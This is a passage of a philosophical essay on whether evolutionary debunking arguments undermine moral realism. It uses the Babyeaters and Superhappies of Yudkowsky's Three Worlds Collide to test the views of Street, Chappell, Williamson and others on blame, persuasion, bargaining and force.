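Street thinks that value depends on our attitudes, but she doesn't conclude that we know nothing about it. On her view, neither species need be mistaken about its own reasons. So anyone who says that the aliens are in error, in Chappell's sense, has to answer her.

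### Whether selection could have favoured true beliefs

David Enoch, who also raised the shmagency objection, proposed an answer in 2010. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors to survive, so it favoured beliefs that led them towards something good. Many such beliefs will be true, even if nobody detected a moral truth. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* explanation because a third thing explains why the beliefs match the truths, though neither causes the other. Similarly, two church clocks may agree because one person set both. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, makes the underlying logical point that even if the adaptive link account is true, the same thing might explain both our moral intuitions and the moral facts.

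Enoch's premise that survival is good is itself a value judgment, and Street will say that selection gave us that one too. The aliens can also use it. Culling kept their ancestors' tribes alive, so if survival is good, their approval of culling led them towards something good. At most, this supports the belief that culling had some value when food was short, which a human could accept. It doesn't support the belief that the winnowing is good in itself now that they could have fewer children. But the premise also can't support our belief that eating a talking child would be wrong even if it helped the tribe survive.

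Chappell adds that sympathy and altruism are more likely to evolve in social animals that gain a lot from cooperating, form lasting pairs and invest heavily in their young. Given that a species evolved this way, it is no coincidence if its members have roughly correct views about friendship, love and pain. The realist can therefore explain why our lineage might have come closer to the moral truth than one that spawned hundreds of young at a time. A Babyeater would reply that a species with so few young never had the chance to learn what is good about the winnowing. Each side can explain the other's error only by assuming its own morality.

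Other realists have defended one or both horns of Street's dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Even if he is right, a realist still has to explain why selection in the aliens' pen failed to track moral truth. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a particular normative claim and argues that realists can accept one horn if it is true and the other if it is false, so evolution adds nothing to their existing worries about knowledge. That would answer Street's argument, but the older worries would remain, including the one raised in the Babyeater philosopher's speech.

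### Starting from judgments that nobody can prove

Chappell thinks realists can assume some of their own morality without embarrassment. He borrows an example from Parfit, in which a despot orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We couldn't do it, but our failure wouldn't show that the clock was wrong.

Chappell thinks Parfit conceded too much. Parfit granted that if evolution had produced most of our normative beliefs, this would count strongly against our ability to recognise which of them are credible, but he argued that it hadn't. Chappell points out that if evolution didn't cause these beliefs, then upbringing, culture or some other natural process did. Moral truths can't have caused them, since on Parfit's view such truths have no effects. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), Chappell says that Parfit's approach makes his view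 depend on the results of empirical research. Parfit replied in print that we can't defensibly assume the worst about every possible cause.

Chappell recommends *default trust*, which means relying on our moral beliefs unless our other beliefs give us reason to stop. We believe that helping others is good, so when we learn that selection made us inclined to help, we can conclude that its influence was good in this respect. Chappell admits that this looks circular and won't persuade a sceptic, but he thinks nobody can justify anything, including science, to a person who doubts everything. Someone with strange prior beliefs could, as coherently as the machine, take every past sunrise as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow, and hardly anyone trusts induction less because of this.

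Street argues that there are countless coherent systems of value, and that if only a few are close to the truth, ours is probably not among them. She compares the realist to someone who insists, without evidence, that she has won the New York Lottery. Chappell answers that a lottery has a physical mechanism that gives every ticket the same chance, and no such mechanism decided whether pain is bad. He thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and that nothing in Street's argument requires him to give the two views equal odds.

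Some critics say Street's argument would prove too much. Selection also influenced how we judge evidence, so if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it may also refute realism about reasons for belief. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes this as a common response. Katia Vavova goes further and argues that this kind of debunking leads to scepticism about everything. Katzke defends Street against both Vavova and Parfit in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*. Street has an answer for perception, because it is obvious why an animal that sees fires and predators will outlive one that doesn't. Induction is harder for her, since anyone who cites its past successes as evidence that it will keep working is already using induction.

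The aliens could use these replies just as well. A Babyeater can keep its default trust in the winnowing, be thankful that its ancestors had such crowded pens, and think it overwhelmingly likely that eating children is good. Chappell accepts this, saying that there is nothing wrong with the structure of the views he rejects and that they are "just wrong on the substance". His argument therefore shows that a human can consistently go on condemning the winnowing, but neither species can use it to find out which of them is right.

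Chappell also argues that Street's theory is self-defeating. On her constructivism, anyone in the coherent Caligula's position ought to torture people. But many realists judge that they shouldn't torture people even if they were in that position. If this judgment survives scrutiny, constructivism implies that it's true, and so contradicts itself. Street accepts that she has to show that realism can't survive scrutiny from anyone's point of view. A Babyeater realist could make the same argument against her, by judging that it should eat its young even if it came to have human values.

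### The same words with different evidence

Two parties can make the same claim with different evidence, as when two brothers each accuse the other of leaving the gate open but only one remembers closing it. Chappell's positive theory treats the moral case similarly. He thinks there is a fact about which psychologies are *fitting*, meaning roughly that they respond to reasons as they really are. A fitting mind accepts valid inferences, expects the future to resemble the past and takes the badness of pain as a starting point. Its conclusions are justified, and if true they can be knowledge. On this theory, a human horrified by the winnowing may know that it is wrong, while an equally confident Babyeater has no justification for believing that it is right.

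Humans would be lucky to have such a mind, but Chappell distinguishes this from being right by luck. A woman born with good eyesight is lucky, but she isn't guessing when she reads a road sign. The comparison holds only if our moral sense resembles good eyesight, and the Babyeater philosopher will say that its own does. If Chappell is right, we *could* know that the aliens are in error, but we have no test that both sides would accept.

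Parfit thought that imaginary dissenters like the Babyeaters were no great threat. He was much more worried that many real people might disagree with us even under ideal conditions, because we would then have to believe that only we could recognise the truth. "How could we be so special?" he asked. Chappell thinks actual disagreement matters when it is a sign that someone has made a mistake. If your thermometer and mine differ, one of them is probably faulty, and it could be mine. But an alien who has reasoned flawlessly from other starting points gives us no evidence that we have made a mistake by our own standards, so we would learn nothing from meeting it that we couldn't have learned by imagining it.

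Whether we could know that the aliens are the ones in error depends on how we describe the method each species uses. If the method is "believe what seems self-evident after careful reflection", both species use it, and it has misled at least one of them. Chappell prefers a narrower description that includes each species' starting points, so that we assess the human and alien methods separately, because the rationality of a belief shouldn't depend on how many strange creatures exist elsewhere. But any dogmatist can make his method look reliable by including his convictions in its description.

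Killoren offers a different reason to discount the aliens' opinion, using an example that closely resembles their case. A disease kills everyone in Tribe A to whom slavery seems permissible, and another kills everyone in Tribe B to whom it seems wrong. Lisa, a survivor from Tribe A, visits Tribe B and finds that everyone accepts slavery. Killoren thinks this should hardly trouble her. She would have found the same unanimity even if only 1% of the tribe had accepted slavery before the disease struck, so her encounter with their opinion is *rigged*. The disease in her own tribe spared her without changing her intuition, and Killoren thinks this gives her no reason to distrust it.

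The early Babyeaters treated lenient parents as traitors, so a human visitor could discount their unanimity as Lisa does. But human parents who neglected their young left few descendants, so an alien visitor could discount our unanimity for the same reason. Killoren accepts this result. Rick, a survivor from Tribe B, may reason just as Lisa does, and the two could rationally keep disagreeing even after agreeing on all the relevant facts.

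Lisa probably isn't entitled to treat the two cases so differently. Given that she is alive, slavery was certain to seem wrong to her, whether or not it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, finding that it seems wrong should leave her odds unchanged, just as Tribe B's unanimity does. Killoren could answer that Lisa doesn't treat her own intuition as a statistic about survivors, and that slavery's seeming wrong to her gives her a reason to believe that it is, unless something defeats that reason. But then Lisa is relying on the same default trust as Chappell, and Rick can equally rely on it.

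A realist would do better to use evidence that the aliens recognise. Adult Babyeaters presumably know what agony is like, and they hear their children protest. If anyone can learn that agony is bad just by being in it, the aliens have the same evidence against the winnowing that we have, and humans needn't claim special insight. Street would not grant this, because she argues against a realist understanding of the badness of pain. A Babyeater might grant it and still think the winnowing is worth the agony, as an army might think a just war is worth the suffering it causes.

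### Williamson's realism and the question of what to do

In a more recent defence of realism, the British philosopher Timothy Williamson treats moral knowledge as ordinary. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, explains how Williamson's 2025 book answers Street. Street had imagined two communities much like those of Moral Twin Earth, and said that no independent standard determines whose use of "good" is better. Williamson asks why this should stop both communities from stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. In his view, their attitudes determine only which property the word picks out, and something similar is true of every word.

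If we apply this reply to the Babyeaters, both species can know a lot about value, each in its own sense of the word. That defeats scepticism, but by making both sides right, much as Yudkowsky does. Williamson adds that one community's distinction may be more *natural*, meaning that it matches a real division in the world, as "gold" does and "gold or bought on a Wednesday" doesn't. That would give the two species something to disagree about. But it isn't obvious that human goodness, with its long list of ingredients, would be more natural than the alien kind.

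Clarke-Doane accepts much of Williamson's realism but denies that it settles what to do. Suppose a traveller knows everything we ought to do and everything we "ought-twin" to do, where "ought-twin" expresses another community's standard. The traveller still has to decide which standard to follow. Saying that we ought to follow the first doesn't help, because we ought-twin to follow the second. Naturalness doesn't settle the matter either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. If one community's favourite foods all turned out to contain a particular chemical element, its word might pick out the more natural property, but nobody would conclude that the community had better taste.

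One could reply that knowing what one ought to do *is* having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks whether "settled" states a fact or expresses a commitment. If it states a fact, the other community has a twin of that fact. If it expresses a commitment, something other than knowledge ended the deliberation. He thinks the only philosophers who can avoid the problem are those who, like Gibbard, explain "What ought I to do?" in terms of the question of what to do. Chappell would presumably deny that the concept of a decisive reason has a twin, and say that the aliens have the same concept but misapply it. His answer to Clarke-Doane would then depend on his case that the two species share a concept.

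Clarke-Doane also doubts that deciding what to do requires moral knowledge. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that she can reach him and that he will die if she doesn't, but not also that it would be good to help.

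## What the verdict changes in dealing with the aliens

The humans in *Three Worlds Collide* are much like someone who sees a child drowning. They know that the alien children run from the adults and protest. The ship's engineer works out that a child's brain, which is hard crystal, survives in the adult's stomach for about a month, probably in great pain. Two officers are ready to go to war at once, and neither asks whether the aliens have a reason to stop.

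The crew could blame the Babyeaters, try to persuade them, bargain with them or use force. Calling the aliens unreasonable, and not just hostile, matters for blame but much less for the other responses.

### Blame

As Williams saw, blaming people seems to imply that they had a reason to act differently. If it does, Chappell and the Kantians can blame the Babyeaters, but Williams and Street probably can't. They would have to settle for something like Harman's judgment that the winnowing is terrible but not wrong *of* the aliens.

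But having a reason to stop may not make the aliens blameworthy. On Chappell's view, humans are lucky to have minds that respond to a child's pain as it deserves, so the Babyeaters have been unlucky. A teacher can mark an answer wrong without blaming the pupil if the mistake came from a misprint in the textbook. The Babyeaters themselves excuse large groups for reasonable mistakes. A human who excused them in the same way would think them badly wrong but not blame them.

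### Persuasion

Whether an argument will change someone's mind depends on their psychology, so the aliens could have a decisive reason to stop eating babies and never respond to it. Kantians have the most reason to keep talking to the aliens, because they think the aliens already accept the premises of the argument for stopping.

When the aliens in the story learn that humans don't eat their young, they first try to persuade them to start. Part of their plea appeals to principles they consider universal. They argue that parents who have hundreds of children and eat most of them put their offspring under stronger selection, so their species will evolve faster and last longer. One officer points out that humans already select among millions of sperm and hundreds of eggs, and wonders whether the aliens could do something similar. The ship's psychologist replies that the aliens were eating babies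 millions of years before they knew about evolution. Refuting their argument therefore wouldn't make them stop, just as no human on the ship would start eating children if the argument turned out to be sound.

Persuading the Babyeaters that they are wrong could be worse than failing to persuade them. The psychologist warns that they have no concept of forgiveness, and that if they came to believe they had done wrong on this scale, they would hunt down and exterminate themselves. So even someone who is certain that the aliens have a decisive reason to stop might have good reason not to convince them of it.

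The people who argued about this in 2008 and 2011 were also thinking of powerful machines with arbitrary goals, like the one that wants only pencils. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) introduces Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people. Bostrom stated the worry in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. He takes no stand, in a passage quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*, on whether Parfit's man with the Tuesday preference is irrational, and says only that such a man could be very intelligent. Chappell can therefore accept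 that the pencil machine is possible and that nobody could argue it out of its goal, but still deny that it is fully reasonable.

### Bargaining

One LessWrong participant thought that Yudkowsky's theory made it hard to see how anyone could negotiate with the aliens. Suppose a human tells a Babyeater that they should sign a treaty against antimatter weapons. If "should" refers to the human standard, the statement may be true but is of no interest to the alien.

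Another participant answered that the two sides don't need to share a "should". Given that armed Babyeaters exist, signing may be the right thing to do, and given that armed humans exist, it may also be the babyeating thing to do. Each side then signs for its own reasons, as a buyer and a seller do. The objector agreed that "we should sign" was supposed to mean this, but thought it was the natural way to say it and that the theory had ruled it out. "Let us sign" is only a proposal, so it can't be true or false. Someone else suggested that "should" has a separate sense, about rationality, in which "we should sign" is true for and interesting to both sides.

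Signing is rationally advisable for each side in Hubin's sense, and that seems to settle the matter. Chappell may think humans and aliens also share a deeper "should", but the negotiators don't need it.

Both sides need an interest in keeping the treaty as well as in signing it. Akon, who commands the human ship, thinks he is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The Babyeaters could have fired first and fled. They held their fire, even though the survival of their whole species was at stake and the humans were risking only one ship. Akon refuses to fire on them in return. He is relying only on their sense of honour towards other adults, not on their being reasonable about children. Where neither side has such a sense, a treaty needs penalties or the prospect of future dealings. The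 Babyeaters punish even those who fail to punish others, so they might be unusually good at keeping treaties.

But such a treaty would do nothing for the children, who aren't parties to it. The two species' interests overlap on antimatter but conflict on the winnowing.

### Force

People would stop a bear from eating a child without asking what the bear had reason to do. The case for rescuing the alien children by force similarly depends on what happens to them, whether a rescue would work and how many people it would kill. One officer asks whether Babyeaters who wanted to eat human children would be right to do so, and the pilot agrees that it makes no difference whose children they are. Someone who thinks the aliens are perfectly reasonable can make the same case for a rescue.

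A rescue also raises the question of what to do when the children grow up and want to eat their own young. The crew's best idea is to alter the children so they never develop the desire, sterilise the adults, and imprison or kill those who resist. The verdict might matter more here. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis contrasts old birds that teach young ones to fly with a poultry-keeper who shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought that only an objective standard, binding on both teacher and pupil, could keep such shaping from being tyranny. In an essay on the book, Joe Carlsmith argues against much of it, but agrees that such a standard, if it exists, could give people a kind of authority to affect others' values that is harder to find without one.

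On this reasoning, Chappell could say that altering the children helps them see what matters, while Yudkowsky would have to admit that he is giving them human preferences. But changing a child's brain isn't much like teaching the child to fly, even if the resulting values are correct. A better defence is that the children don't yet have the adults' desire, so the alteration would protect what they already care about. This defence requires no view about reasons, but the story soon uses it against humans.

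### The Superhappies and their offer

A third ship arrives, carrying a far more advanced species that the humans call the Superhappies. They communicate through sex, during which they share thoughts and feelings, and they have abolished bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves. They also feel other creatures' suffering, and find it monstrous that humans have the technology to end such suffering but let it continue. Akon protests that humans have chosen this. The Superhappies' spokeswoman answers that human children haven't, because a child in pain doesn't think about what the pain means and only wants it to stop.

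Readers disagreed about how closely the two cases match. In the comments on *Super Happy People*, the chapter that introduces the Superhappies, one reader opposed a war on the Babyeaters because a stronger species might one day treat humans the same way. Michael Vassar thought the parallel was imperfect because humans can see the Superhappies' way of life as perhaps a better expression of human values, while Babyeaters feel no such attraction to the human way of life. Someone else replied that the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too but think eating the young matters far more, much as humans think deciding for themselves matters more than avoiding some pain.

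A human who used Parfit's agony argument against the Babyeaters can't dismiss this criticism by saying we like our way of life. He has to explain what our pain is good for. Some of it warns us of injuries, and some may be inseparable from love or achievement, but it would be surprising if all of it were worth keeping.

The Superhappies propose that each species change its values and receive something in return:

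- The Babyeaters would go on eating their young, but only before the young become sentient. The Superhappies would alter the children's development to make this possible.
- Humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them shortly before they became sentient, to compensate the Babyeaters.
- Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies would come to want more complex pleasures, acquire a sense of humour and make art that humans enjoy.

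The Superhappies expect the Babyeaters to refuse, and they intend to impose the changes by force if necessary. Akon observes that they are still offering the Babyeaters more than the humans were going to, since the crew hadn't thought about compensation. One reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter containing the proposal, called it absurdly one-sided, because jokes and art are poor compensation for losing one's identity. Another asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting species that all pulled the Superhappies' values in the same direction. A realist should find this troubling, because a value doesn't become more worth having when more species hold it.

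### The two endings

The humans have just discovered that a ship like theirs can make a star explode, destroying the routes between stars that pass through it. If they destroyed the star where the three ships met, the Superhappies couldn't reach humanity, but nobody could reach the Babyeaters' children either. Akon is inclined to accept the offer.

Yudkowsky had written two endings by the time he published this chapter on 3 February 2009, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Three Worlds Decide (5/8)*. He told readers that the second would become the "True Ending" only if someone thought of it in the comments. One reader suggested blowing up the sun of Huygens, the human colony the ship had come from, so that the Superhappies could still reach the Babyeaters but not the rest of humanity.

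*[SEQ RERUN] Normal Ending* sums up one ending as humanity accepting the bargain. In that ending, a quarter of the ship's crew commit suicide, and many parents on Earth kill themselves and their children before the Superhappies arrive. Those who remain go through with the change. In the other ending, the ship's Confessor, the officer who guards the crew's sanity, stuns Akon and takes command. The crew return to Huygens and destroy its sun with less than four hours' warning, killing fifteen billion people and themselves. Yudkowsky took the endings' labels, "Normal" and "True", from visual novels, a kind of interactive fiction, so the labels don't show which choice he thought was right.

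The main views would give Akon different advice at the moment of the proposal.

- Chappell would tell him to ask what in the offer is worth wanting. Less pointless pain is, and so is an end to the children's agony. A desire to eat infants who feel nothing may be more like the passion for bottle tops, unless it leaves less room for loving one's children.
- A Kantian would object to how the Superhappies treat a refusal. Their spokeswoman says that human choice matters less to her species' values than to Akon's, and Korsgaard would say that she owes his objection more than that. Akon should hold out for terms that everyone could accept. But blowing up Huygens would also mean killing billions of people who never agreed to it.
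- Street would tell each human to work out what he or she cares about most. Akon might turn out to have conclusive reason to accept and the pilot conclusive reason to resist, with neither of them making a mistake.
- Yudkowsky would have Akon judge both outcomes by the standard that "right" names now. The altered humans would be glad of the change, but this gladness would no more make it right than the pill made killing right. The present standard also cares about the alien children and the people of Huygens, so it doesn't obviously favour either ending.
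- An expressivist would also start from the norms he accepts now, but he might wonder whether the Superhappies' greater sympathy is an improvement that he would come to endorse.
- An error theorist would say that neither choice is wrong and leave Akon to decide by what he cares about.

By this point, it matters a great deal to Akon whether humans are unreasonable, and hardly at all whether the Babyeaters are. If Chappell is right that some desires are contrary to reason, our attachment to parts of our own suffering could be one of them, and Akon would then have a reason to give it up even if no human wanted to. On a Humean view, he has such a reason only if something humans already care about supports the change. Akon raises the question when he wonders why humans only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger. The Confessor reassures him that the Superhappies aren't asking the same question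 as humans, so their way of life is no evidence that humanity went wrong. Akon replies that he learned the theory as a child, but that it makes no difference when he thinks of the finger.
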